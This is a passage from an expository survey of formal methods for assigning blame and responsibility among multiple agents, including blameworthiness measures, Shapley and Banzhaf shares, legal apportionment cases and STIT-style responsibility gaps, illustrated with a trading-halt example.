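Degree of blame does not account for what the agent would have had to give up to act differently. Suppose Bob's only way to save Tom was to sacrifice his own life, which would certainly have worked, and he did nothing. People would not usually blame him.

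Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define a measure called blameworthiness, which compares what the agent did, a, with an alternative, a′. First, calculate how much more likely the harm was, given the agent's beliefs:

δ = probability of the harm if it does a − probability of the harm if it does a′,

or 0 if that difference is negative. Then reduce δ according to how much more a′ would have cost than a:

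blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of a′)/N.

If a′ costs no more than a, the extra cost is 0. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The analyst chooses it to reflect how much costs should matter in the situation, and a larger N makes them matter less. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value obtained across the alternatives.

If A was sure that B and C would sell, it believed that a halt was certain if it sold and impossible if it didn't, so δ is 1. Suppose that not selling would have cost A $30,000. A's blameworthiness is then 0.7 if N is $100,000 and 0.9 if N is $300,000. Two analysts who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about A's blameworthiness, and they can't use the definition to settle the disagreement because it has no rule for choosing N.

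B was sure that C would sell, so it believed that trading would halt with probability 0.2 whether or not B itself sold. B's δ is therefore 0, and so is its blameworthiness, however little B would have lost by not selling. B's degree of blame was 0.1, because the calculation of blame also considers the case where C didn't sell. Blameworthiness takes C's sale as given, so it has the same trouble with overdetermination as the but-for test.

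An agent has a separate degree of blameworthiness for each outcome. Suppose six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would reduce one person's chance of death to 0.2 without helping the other five. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, someone who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for that person's death and 0 for each of the others. The measure doesn't depend on intention. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death by this definition, even though they were trying to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately.

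In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) show how a computer could learn the probabilities and values from records of past decisions. They assume that people are more likely to choose options with higher expected value. This assumption could cause problems if the records contain bad habits. If doctors regularly skipped a tedious check, the system might infer that the check was very burdensome, and so assign little blame to a doctor who skipped it.

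### When a group could have prevented the harm

B's score of 0 is part of a wider problem with groups. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen who share a lake. If 10 or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. Each is right that his own choice makes almost no difference, so his blameworthiness is close to 0, even though together the fishermen could easily have saved the fish.

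Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blameworthiness of the group. They compare the probability of the harm as things stood with its probability if the group had coordinated, for example by paying for sensors to monitor everyone's catch. The cost of coordinating reduces the result, just as the cost of an action does for one agent. The group's blameworthiness is close to 1 if the fishermen could have agreed on limits over a drink, and close to 0 if no two of them spoke the same language. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blameworthiness among its members with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory.

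They work through a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. All seven would like it to pass, but some would benefit from voting no as long as it passes without them. Five vote no, and the bill fails. The first of these five believed that each of the others was 60% likely to vote yes. She also believed that any number of members could apply social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, and that each one who did would raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. The table shows her blameworthiness and that of other members whose beliefs, costs or votes differed from hers in one respect.

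| Member | Whole committee | That member |
|---|---|---|
| The first member | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Thought pressure would add only 3 points each | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Thought the others were 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The member who voted yes is still somewhat blameworthy, because she could have put pressure on the others. The member who thought pressure was less effective is more blameworthy than the first, because her own vote mattered more if she could not rely on pressure, although the committee is less blameworthy. Each row uses a different member's beliefs, so we can't add up the last column to get the committee's total. An investigator who wanted consistent scores would have to use the same beliefs for everyone, such as those of a reasonable member.

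Some philosophers would not divide the group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who compares a group's wrongdoing to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of its ingredients, so nobody can say how much of the flavour is due to the carrots.

### Agents that act repeatedly

So far each agent has acted once. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider agents that act over several rounds, each seeing only part of the situation. Each agent has a policy, a rule that determines how it acts on the information it has. Its own earlier acts and those of other agents can change that information.

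In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water and will take either one unless the water is already poisoned. He poisons it the first time, leaves it alone the second time, and the victim dies. Changing only the first act would not save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water the second time. An analyst also has to stop him from acting the second time. By the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore a pair of acts: poisoning the water and later leaving it alone.

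It seems wrong to count leaving the water alone as part of the cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a condition called Counterfactual Eligibility to exclude it. An act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined alternative. The assassin left the water alone because he knew it was poisoned, and in the alternative it was not. The 2015 definition gets this example right, but it violates the condition in other examples.

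The example also shows how an agent could manipulate its score. If the assassin had planned to use only his first chance, his degree of responsibility would be 1. Because he was ready to try again, the analyst has to hold his second act fixed, and his degree under the adapted measure falls to 1/2. His greater determination to kill therefore lowers his score. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own fixed acts out of s. They also average m/s over all the causes and the ways of showing that each is a cause, instead of using only the largest value.

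The definitions were tested on a card game in which two agents played as a team against two opponents. For each of five deck sizes, the test used 50 simulated games that the agents failed to win. Where the agents took 12 actions between them, the 2015 definition wrongly counted at least 2 of the actions as parts of causes in half of those games, judged by Counterfactual Eligibility, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least 3. The 2015 definition also often broke a second condition, which requires a cause and the facts held fixed with it to contain nothing unnecessary.

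Correcting these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112%, depending on how the degrees were calculated. These figures add together the changes for both agents and come from the games with the largest changes, so they are not typical. The only errors counted are violations of the two conditions that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed, so someone who rejected those conditions could keep the original scores.

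Even without corrections, the choice of averaging method can affect which agent seems more responsible. In one five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw, there were 19 ways to show that some of the agents' acts had caused the draw. As the researchers took more of these into account, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other. They knew both agents' policies and every chance event in the game, which an investigator of a real failure would usually have to estimate.

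## Dividing one harm into shares with the Shapley value

The traders' degrees of responsibility add up to 2, so we can't use them directly to divide one bill among three operators. Shapley values always add up to the total harm. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of how to share the gains or costs that people produce together. Friedenberg and Halpern used the Shapley value to divide a committee's blameworthiness among its members, but it can also divide the harm itself.

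### The six orders

The calculation starts from a characteristic function, v, which gives the harm that each coalition would have produced if its members had acted and the other agents had not. If the halt counts as 1 unit of harm, then

v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC) = 1, and v = 0 for every other coalition.

Only v(ABC) describes what happened. The other values come from setting some agents' sales to zero and running the equation for H.

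If the agents join one at a time, in any order, the agent whose sale first brings the total to 3 or more adds the whole harm.

| Order | Units sold after each step | Agent that adds the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, C, B | 2, 3, 4 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

A adds the harm in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. A's share is therefore 2/3, and B's and C's are 1/6 each. For n agents, the formula for agent i's share is

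φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that leaves out agent i, and s is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the harm that i adds to theirs. For example, B adds harm only to the coalition containing A alone, and this happens in 1!1!/3! = 1/6 of the orders.

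The orders let us compare each agent with every possible group of the others, and don't describe when the agents actually sold. The but-for test makes only one of these comparisons, so it misses B and C. In cases like this one, where an extra agent never reduces the harm, an agent gets a positive share exactly when its act passes the NESS test.

If 4 units were needed for a halt, whichever agent came last would add the harm, so each share would be 1/3. If only 2 were needed, A's share would still be 2/3, even though A could then have halted trading alone.

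### What the axioms mean for blame

An axiom, in this setting, is a condition that any acceptable rule for dividing the harm should meet. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, rely on a 1985 proof by the economist Peyton Young that only the Shapley value meets these three:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the harm. The victim gets full compensation, but only once.
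- **Symmetry.** Two agents pay the same if they would add the same harm to every group of the others. B and C must therefore have equal shares.
- **Monotonicity.** If the facts change and an agent adds at least as much harm to every group as before, its share does not fall. An agent's share therefore depends only on the harm that it would add itself.

The Shapley value also assigns no share to an agent that never adds any harm, like the man buying a coffee. If an analyst breaks a harm into parts, divides each part among the agents and adds up each agent's shares, the totals will be the same as if the analyst had divided the whole harm at once.

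Suppose again that trading halts for ten minutes at 3 units and for an hour at 4. The first ten minutes divide as before, with 6⅔ minutes for A and 1⅔ each for B and C. The other fifty minutes required all 4 units, so each agent gets 16⅔ of them. In total, A is responsible for 23⅓ minutes, and B and C for 18⅓ each. Describing the outcome more precisely lowers A's share of the harm from 67% to 39%.

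### Adding the monitor and splitting A

If the model includes M, the monitor that stayed silent, a halt requires M's silence, A's sale and at least one of the other two sales. B adds the harm only when it comes third, after M and A. This happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so B's share is 1/12, and C's is the same. M and A are equally necessary, so each gets half of the remaining 10/12, or 5/12. Adding M lowers A's share from 2/3 to 5/12, although A's sale is still a but-for cause of the halt.

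If A's operator instead runs two agents that sell one unit each, there are four identical sellers, and each gets a share of 1/4 by symmetry. The operator's total share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and B's and C's shares each rise from 1/6 to 1/4, even though the same units are sold.

### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed to study weighted voting, uses the same added harms but gives every coalition equal weight. B can join four coalitions of the other agents: nobody, A, C, and A with C. It adds the harm only when it joins A alone, so its index is 1/4. C's index is also 1/4. A adds the harm when it joins B, C, or both, but not when it joins nobody, so its index is 3/4.

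These figures add up to 5/4, so if the operators paid for the harm in these shares, they would pay 25% more than the harm. The total can also be too low. If a halt needed 4 units, each agent's index would be 1/4, and a quarter of the harm would go unpaid.

The index does handle splitting better. If A splits into two copies, each copy has an index of 3/8, which adds up to the original 3/4. But B's and C's indices also rise to 3/8, so if the analyst scales the figures to add up to 1, the split still lowers the share of A's operator from 3/5 to 1/2.

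### Harm that grows in stages

Ferey and Dehez apply the Shapley value to cases in which one wrong leads to another that makes the damage worse, which they model as "sequential liability games". Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing damage of 60, and a surgeon then treats the injury carelessly, adding 30. The driver's wrong alone would have caused 60, and the surgeon's alone would have caused nothing, because the pedestrian would not have needed surgery. So v(driver) = 60, v(surgeon) = 0 and v(both) = 90.

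| Order | Driver adds | Surgeon adds |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, surgeon | 60 | 30 |
| Surgeon, driver | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 75 | 15 |

The driver pays for all of the first injury and half of the second, because the second injury would not have happened without both wrongs. If a third wrong added more damage, that damage would be split three ways, and so on for longer sequences.

Ferey and Dehez show that two conditions, together with efficiency, are enough to produce this rule. The first is that if a wrong adds no immediate damage, whoever commits it pays the same as whoever commits the next wrong. The second is that nobody's payment depends on damage that occurred before their own wrong. Suppose the first two of three wrongs do no immediate damage and the third does 30. Under the first condition, all three people pay the same, so each pays 10. If the first two wrongs had also done damage,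 the third person would still pay 10, because that damage came earlier.

Other rules can give strange results. One charges each person for all the harm their absence would have prevented, then subtracts the same amount from each charge so that the charges add up to the total harm. If three successive wrongs add 60, 60 and 30, the third person would have to *receive* 10.

### Causation first, then responsibility

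The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment tells courts to divide damages in two steps. First, they separate the damage into parts according to who caused each part. Then, for each part, they assign a percentage of responsibility to each person who caused it. Ferey and Dehez argue that this is the same as calculating a weighted Shapley value, in which the weights represent fault or anything else that justifies unequal treatment. With two wrongs that cause damage d₁ and then d₂, and weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the payments are

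x₁ = d₁ + w₁d₂ and x₂ = w₂d₂.

With equal weights, the driver pays 75 and the surgeon pays 15. If the surgeon's fault deserves a weight of 0.8, the driver pays 66 and the surgeon pays 24.

Their best example is the English case *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the extra damage from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the hospital trust 75%. The bank's share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have paid £109,949.

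Not every court has taken the second step. In an American case, a ship's crew negligently started a fire, and the dock's owner negligently sent the ship away before the fire was out. The court held the dock's owner responsible for all the damage that followed. The Restatement's commentary objects that the later damage would not have occurred without the original fire, so the crew's negligence caused it too. By the same reasoning, the surgeon should not have to pay the whole 30.

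The match between the law and the formula is less impressive than it seems. Ferey and Dehez call a division "unobjectionable" if no group pays less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the extra harm its involvement caused. Economists call the set of these divisions the core. In the surgery case, the driver must pay between 60 and 90, and the surgeon between 0 and 30. In sequential cases, every division in the core is a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights. So the judgment in *Webb* would have fitted the theory whatever percentages the court had chosen. The formula describes the structure of the judgment, but the judges had to choose the 25% themselves.

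### When there were more causes than the harm needed

No unobjectionable division exists when a harm is overdetermined. If either of two fires would have destroyed a house worth D, each fire-starter must pay at least D, because that is the harm each would have caused alone. But neither may pay anything, because neither fire added to the harm the other would have caused. Ferey and Dehez accept that the core is empty, and point out that the Shapley value still charges each person D/2.

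The trading case does have a core, but its only division makes A pay everything. B added nothing to the harm that A and C would have caused without B, so B must pay nothing, and the same is true of C. A court that wanted to charge B and C would have to drop the principle that nobody pays for more than the extra harm they caused, as the Shapley value does. Choosing the Shapley value over the core in such cases is much like choosing NESS over the but-for test.

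A companion article, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), describes a case with the same structure. Three firms release 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, and anything above 75 units kills the fish. Killing the fish takes the largest polluter and either of the others, so the Shapley shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Dividing responsibility in proportion to the amount of chemical would give about 45%, 27% and 27%.

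In another of their cases, a railway bridge collapses under a load of 16 units. A train weighs 10, and three people have separately left weights of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge. The heaviest weight was enough to make the bridge collapse under the train, and so were the other two together. The shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Shapley value therefore doesn't distinguish someone who could have caused the harm without the others from someone who needed their help, though courts often care about that difference.

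### Cartels and market shares

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Under a 2014 EU directive, an overcharged customer can sue any member of the cartel for the whole loss. That firm can then recover money from the other members according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused", but the directive doesn't explain how to measure it. In *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter argue for dividing the damages by the Shapley value rather than by market share, which is an obvious alternative. They define v(S) as the loss the customer would have suffered if only the firms in S had colluded.

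In one example, a cartel consists of identical cement plants spaced evenly around a lake that ships cannot cross. A builder on the south shore sues. The northern plant sells as much cement as each of the others, but its membership in the cartel had less effect on the price the builder paid because transport is expensive.

Suppose there are three plants, two in the south and one in the north, and the builder lost 90. If only the southern plants had colluded, the loss would have been 60. If the northern plant had colluded with just one of them, competition from the other would have prevented any loss. The Shapley shares are 40 for each southern plant and 10 for the northern one, whereas dividing the loss by equal market shares would give 30 each. The northern plant would have a larger share of a northern builder's loss. If every builder around the lake sued, these differences would cancel out,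 but usually only some customers sue.

Napel and Welter find that market shares typically don't reflect responsibility, and that dividing by profits or equally among the firms mostly doesn't either. This conclusion assumes that responsibility means influence on the price. Their method also requires estimating prices for cartels that never existed. Economists already make similar estimates when assessing proposed mergers, and Napel and Welter expect that even simple models would often do better than market shares. But a firm that would pay less under a different model has a reason to dispute the estimates.

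### When better behaviour brings more blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare five ways of blaming agents for a team's poor performance in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They define the team's loss as the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it should expect from its agents' behavior. For each group of agents, they calculate how much the result would improve if that group behaved as well as possible while the others stayed the same.

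Three of the paper's methods have not come up yet. "Marginal contribution" assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made alone, so it is a numerical version of the but-for test. "Max-efficient rationality" assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more blame than the improvement that group could have made. "Average participation", the paper's own proposal, divides each group's possible improvement equally among its members, ignoring agents that never make a difference, and averages the results over all groups.

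The table shows which conditions each method always meets. The last row applies the methods to the trading halt, where each agent's best alternative is to sell nothing.

| Condition | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never blames agents for more than the total loss | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blames them for exactly the total loss | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker version |
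| Never blames a group for more than it could have improved | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Equal blame for agents with equal effects | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No blame for agents that never make a difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blame depends only on what the agent adds, and rises with it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better performance never brings more blame | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker version |
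| Shares of the halt for A, B and C | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 4/21, 4/21 |

The second-to-last row matters if the aim is to encourage agents to behave better. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a two-agent game to show how the Shapley value can fail to do this. Each agent chooses 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0, and 2 points if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2. They earn 0.9 points for any other combination.

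If both choose 0, they lose 2 points compared with the best result. Either could have prevented the whole loss by choosing 2, so each gets 1 point of blame. If the first agent chooses 1 instead, the team earns 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. But the second agent can't improve the result while the first is choosing 1, so the first agent gets all 1.1 points of blame, more than before, even though its choice helped the team.

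They prove that no method, including the Shapley value, can assign exactly the total loss, treat equal agents equally, assign no blame to agents that never make a difference, and also guarantee that better performance never brings more blame. Average participation comes closer to rewarding better performance, but it assigns only part of the loss, 5/7 in the trading case. That might be acceptable for an engineer deciding which agent to retrain, but an investor who needs compensation would want the other 2/7.

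They also tested the methods on four simulated agents that earned points when enough of them made a particular choice, which none of them did. When at least two agents were needed, marginal contribution assigned no blame, because no agent could have improved the result alone. The Banzhaf index assigned more blame than the total loss, because it has no rule that fixes the total and, in this case, several agents could each change the result in many of the coalitions.

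When an investigator didn't know exactly how the agents behave, using the single best estimate typically assigned some of them too much blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose giving each agent the lowest share consistent with the evidence, following the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. As the uncertainty grows, more of the loss is blamed on no one.

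### Choosing the characteristic function

The shares depend on v, which the analyst chooses. Suppose A was entitled to sell one unit, while B and C were not entitled to sell any. If the baseline is what each agent was entitled to do, A still sells one unit when left out of a coalition. B and C now cause a halt without A's second unit, because 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any two of the three agents are enough, so each has a share of 1/3, and A's share is half what it was.

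Under the earlier rule that limited each agent to one unit, there would be no harm to divide, because trading would have halted anyway and v measures only harm beyond the baseline.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the best possible behaviour as their baseline, but they recognise that this can conflict with rules. In their example, a driver passes a stop sign and hits a car travelling within the speed limit. The first driver could not have done anything else to avoid the crash, but the second would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based only on results would therefore assign more blame to the second driver. When a clear rule applies, lawful behaviour is a better baseline, because otherwise people could be blamed for obeying the law.

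The characteristic function also leaves out how the harm happened. Suzy's stone breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but either would have broken it, so v(Suzy) = v(Billy) = v(both) = 1, and the Shapley value assigns each of them half the harm. It seems wrong to charge Billy for half the bottle when his stone never touched it. The obvious remedy is to test for actual causation first and divide the harm only among the causes. If records show that C sold after trading had already halted, C gets no share, and A and B get 1/2 each.

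Even then, the analyst has to remove C's sale from the calculation as well as dropping C from the list of agents. If C's unit still counts toward the total, A's 2 units bring it to 3 and B's single unit doesn't, so A gets the entire share. C's sale would then reduce B's share to zero, even though the analyst excluded C because that sale came too late.

### Coalitions that could never have acted

Many coalitions are impossible in practice. The surgeon could not have mistreated an injury that had not happened, yet one of the two orders puts the surgeon first. If the calculation used only the order that could have occurred, the driver's share would be 60 and the surgeon's 30.

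The defence is that the orders are not meant as possible histories. Putting the driver last shows that the surgery would have done no damage without the crash, and this causal dependence is the reason for assigning the driver part of the 30.

This defence works less well when one agent's behaviour depends on another's. Suppose B copies C and sells only if C does. The value of v(AB) then depends on what we assume B does without C. If an intervention forces B to sell, trading halts, and the shares are still 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. If B behaves as it normally would, it sells nothing, so v(AB) = 0. A and C are then both necessary and get 1/2 each, while B gets nothing. A third option is to force B to sell when C is absent but count only the three orders in which C comes before B, which gives A 2/3, C 1/3 and B nothing.

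An analyst who wants to measure the effect of each sale should force B to sell. To find out whose decisions led to the halt, it makes more sense to let B copy C. The analyst needs to state which version they used when reporting the shares, because C's share could be anything from 1/6 to 1/2.

### Negative shares

Some acts reduce the harm. Suppose a fourth trader, D, buys one unit while the others sell, so that net sales are 3 and trading still halts. D would have prevented a halt if only A and B, or only A and C, had sold. D's Shapley value is −1/6. A's is 1/2, and B's and C's are 1/3 each, so the three sellers' shares total 7/6.

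The sellers might owe D a payment, as they might owe a reward to someone who rescues part of a cargo, but D may have bought the unit only to make a profit. The analyst could instead treat D's purchase as part of the background. A halt then requires all 4 units of sales, so A, B and C get 1/3 each. This avoids the negative share but also reduces A's share.

Averaging can also hide negative contributions. In one of Ferey and Dehez's cases, A and B push a parked car with forces of 5 and 20, while C pulls it the other way with a force of 15. A net force of at least 10 in either direction destroys the car. B or C alone would have destroyed it, but together, without A, they would have exerted a net force of only 5. A's small push was therefore a but-for cause of the damage. All three Shapley values are 1/3, so the final shares don't show that B and C each reduce the harm in one of the six orders.

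Ferey and Dehez exclude some of these cases from their theory of sequential liability. One person may cause a disease and another may then cause the victim's death. If the law awards less for a death than for a long illness, the second wrong reduces the damages. A formula that rewarded the second person for this reduction would be hard to defend in court.

### Splitting agents and merging them

Splitting A reduces its operator's share from 2/3 to 1/2 when the threshold is 3, but increases it from 1/3 to 1/2 when the threshold is 4, because the operator then controls two of four necessary agents instead of one of three. An operator who could predict the threshold could therefore choose the number of copies that minimised its share.

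Grouping copies by operator before the calculation removes this opportunity. If the analyst also needs a figure for each copy, they can use a variant called the Owen value, which divides the harm among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. A's copies would get 1/3 each, and their total would stay at 2/3. But grouping requires knowing who operates each agent.

Another approach is to treat each seller as a group of sellers with one unit each. Symmetry then gives each unit an equal share, so A gets 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each, the same result as dividing the harm by units sold. This works for identical units of an asset, but a surgeon's bad advice has no obvious equivalent unit.

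### The cost of trying every coalition

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra agent. Three agents have 8 coalitions, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. Each coalition might need its own simulation. This also applies when the "agents" are members of a simulated AI population or steps in a replayed run. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' tests with four agents, a standard Shapley calculation took about 2 seconds on a laptop, but the cautious version that allows for uncertain behaviour took more than 90 seconds.

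Analysts can instead sample random orders and average the harm that each agent adds. With 1,000 orders, the estimate of B's share would typically be within about 0.01 of the true 1/6. Sampling is much less useful for very small shares. If 1,000 identical agents contribute to one halt, each has a true share of 0.001, but in 1,000 random orders more than a third of them would probably never add the harm, so their estimated shares would be zero. The analyst doesn't need to sample in that case, because the agents' shares are equal by symmetry, but cases with many agents that all behave differently are difficult.

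Sampling also can't correct a mistake in v. If the simulation is wrong about what A and B would have done without C, more samples will only make the wrong answer more precise.

### Do rules for sharing a surplus suit blame?

Partners who share a profit have to divide exactly the amount they earned. Compensation is similar, because the victim should recover the loss once. But blame has no fixed total. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot, most people would not think each is only half as blameworthy as a lone assassin.

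It is also not obvious that payments should always add up to the harm. Ferey and Dehez point out that discouraging carelessness may require charging people more in total than the harm. In the surgery case, it might mean charging the driver 90 and the surgeon 30, so that each faces the full cost of their own carelessness. The victim, who lost 90, would then be overcompensated unless the extra 30 went to someone else. Ferey and Dehez suggest staying within the core and choosing the division that gives the best incentives.

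Symmetry is reasonable if the only question is how much harm each agent added. But if B knew that its sale was dangerous and C could not have known, they deserve different amounts of blame even though their sales had identical effects. Young warned that the axiom isn't plausible when people differ in some other way that ought to affect the division. Weights can account for such differences, but then the shares depend partly on a judgement of fault that the Shapley value cannot supply.

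The rule that an agent gets no share if it never adds any harm suits compensation better than blame. Someone who tries to poison a person but uses sugar by mistake has caused no harm to compensate, but he is still to blame for trying to kill.

Partners in a business can also reject an unfair division and leave. The core was originally meant to prevent this by giving every group at least what it could earn alone, so that no group has a reason to leave. People who have jointly caused a harm cannot go back and cause it separately, so the core needs a different justification in liability cases. Ferey and Dehez justify it by the principle that nobody should pay for more harm than they caused, which makes A pay for the entire trading halt. Anyone who prefers shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 must explain why B and C should pay for a halt that neither could have prevented by staying out of the market.

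## Asking who could have prevented the harm

A could have prevented the trading halt by staying out of the market, but B and C could not. Some logicians base responsibility on this kind of power. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call an agent counterfactually responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and, at some point beforehand, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the agent might face.

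If A had sold nothing, B and C could have sold at most 2 units, so A is counterfactually responsible for the halt. If B had sold nothing, A and C could still have sold 3, so B is not responsible, and neither is C.

The but-for test is easier to meet because it holds the other agents' actions fixed. If C had sold nothing, A and B would still have halted trading with their 3 units, and B's sale would have been a but-for cause. But B would not have been counterfactually responsible, because C was free to sell and B could not have stopped C from selling.

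An agent can also be responsible for an outcome because it guaranteed that outcome. The agent's act must make the outcome certain whatever the others do, and the outcome must not have been inevitable. The second condition keeps agents from being responsible for facts that no one could have changed, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Logicians say that an agent who meets both conditions "sees to it that" the outcome occurs, and they study such claims in STIT logics, named after the initials.

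No trader saw to the halt, because A's 2 units were not enough without at least one more. If 2 units had been enough, A would have seen to the halt but could not have prevented it, because B and C could have sold 2 units between them.

### Agents that take turns

In a strategic game, every agent chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. In an extensive-form game, agents take turns, and a tree shows every possible sequence of moves. To find out where an agent could have prevented a harm, start by marking every ending without the harm, then work backwards:

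- Where the agent moves, mark the point if at least one of its moves leads to a marked point.
- Where someone else moves, mark the point only if all of their moves lead to marked points.

The agent is counterfactually responsible for the harm if the actual sequence of moves passed through a marked point.

In alternating-time temporal logic, a group's name in double angle brackets means that the group can enforce whatever follows (*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, 2023). Before anyone sold, "⟨⟨A⟩⟩ trading never halts" and "⟨⟨B, C⟩⟩ trading never halts" were true, but "⟨⟨B⟩⟩ trading never halts" was false.

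*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) applies the definitions to Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. Under the state's procedure, the governor could grant clemency only if a board recommended it. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison. If the board refuses clemency, neither the board nor the governor is counterfactually responsible. The board could not have guaranteed his release, because the governor might have refused, and the governor never had a choice.

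It seems odd to hold nobody responsible when the board's refusal settled the matter, so Shi also uses a form of "seeing to it". This idea is difficult to apply to games with several moves. One existing version bases responsibility on the strategy an agent was following, but nobody can observe what a governor would have done with a decision that never reached him. Under another, whoever removed the last chance of a different outcome is responsible. By that standard, a doctor who ignores a dying patient for six days and cures him on the seventh deserves full credit for the patient's survival.

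Under Shi's definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had the power to guarantee that outcome from the start, kept that power throughout, and made the move that removed the last alternative. The board meets these conditions when it refuses, so it is responsible for Beach staying in prison. The doctor does not meet them, because the patient could have died on any of the first six days.

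### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

If A runs as two agents, A1 and A2, that sell one unit each, no single seller could have prevented the halt, because the other three could still have sold 3 units. This is a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no single agent is responsible. (Ethicists also use the term for harms caused by machines that are not moral agents, which is a different problem.)

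Adding M, the monitor that could have stopped the sales, removes the gap in responsibility. M could have prevented the halt whatever the sellers did, so M is responsible for it. If A is a single agent, A and M are both responsible. Logicians call this diffusion of responsibility and worry that each agent will blame the other.

This definition seems to close gaps too easily, because it identifies who had the power to prevent a harm but not who had a duty to use it. The passing electrician mentioned earlier, for example, also had a strategy to prevent the halt, which was to unplug a server.

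One mechanism can have both problems. Naumov and Tao describe the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If an enemy attacks and the President does not order a strike in return, nobody is responsible for the lack of one, because the President could not have guaranteed a launch. Either officer might have refused to turn a key.

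Naumov and Tao prove that when a decision is yes or no and everyone can see the earlier moves, a mechanism has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that every possible sequence of moves includes a point where one agent could guarantee either outcome. Their example is a dean who can make a decision herself or leave it to a vote by a committee of three. No committee member can guarantee an outcome alone, but the dean could have decided either way, so she is responsible for whatever the committee chooses.

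In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a related result for mechanisms in which agents move one at a time. Any such mechanism that avoids diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start. But a mechanism can have a dictator and still diffuse responsibility. In a simplified version of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can pass any bill by overriding the President's veto, or kill it by rejecting it. Yet if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

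A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion of responsibility without a dictator. With three or more voters, though, it does so by leaving nobody responsible, because no single voter can guarantee either result.

These theorems are less discouraging than they sound because they require someone to be responsible for every outcome, including harmless ones. With four sellers and a monitor, M is responsible for any halt but is not a dictator, because it cannot force one. The mechanism fails the theorem's standard only because nobody is responsible when trading continues, which doesn't matter to someone investigating a halt. The result about gaps also depends on there being only two options. Naumov and Tao show that if "maybe" is added to yes and no, a mechanism can avoid gaps without a dictator, because one agent may be able to prevent any particular outcome without being able to guarantee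 any of them.

### Making agents act in order

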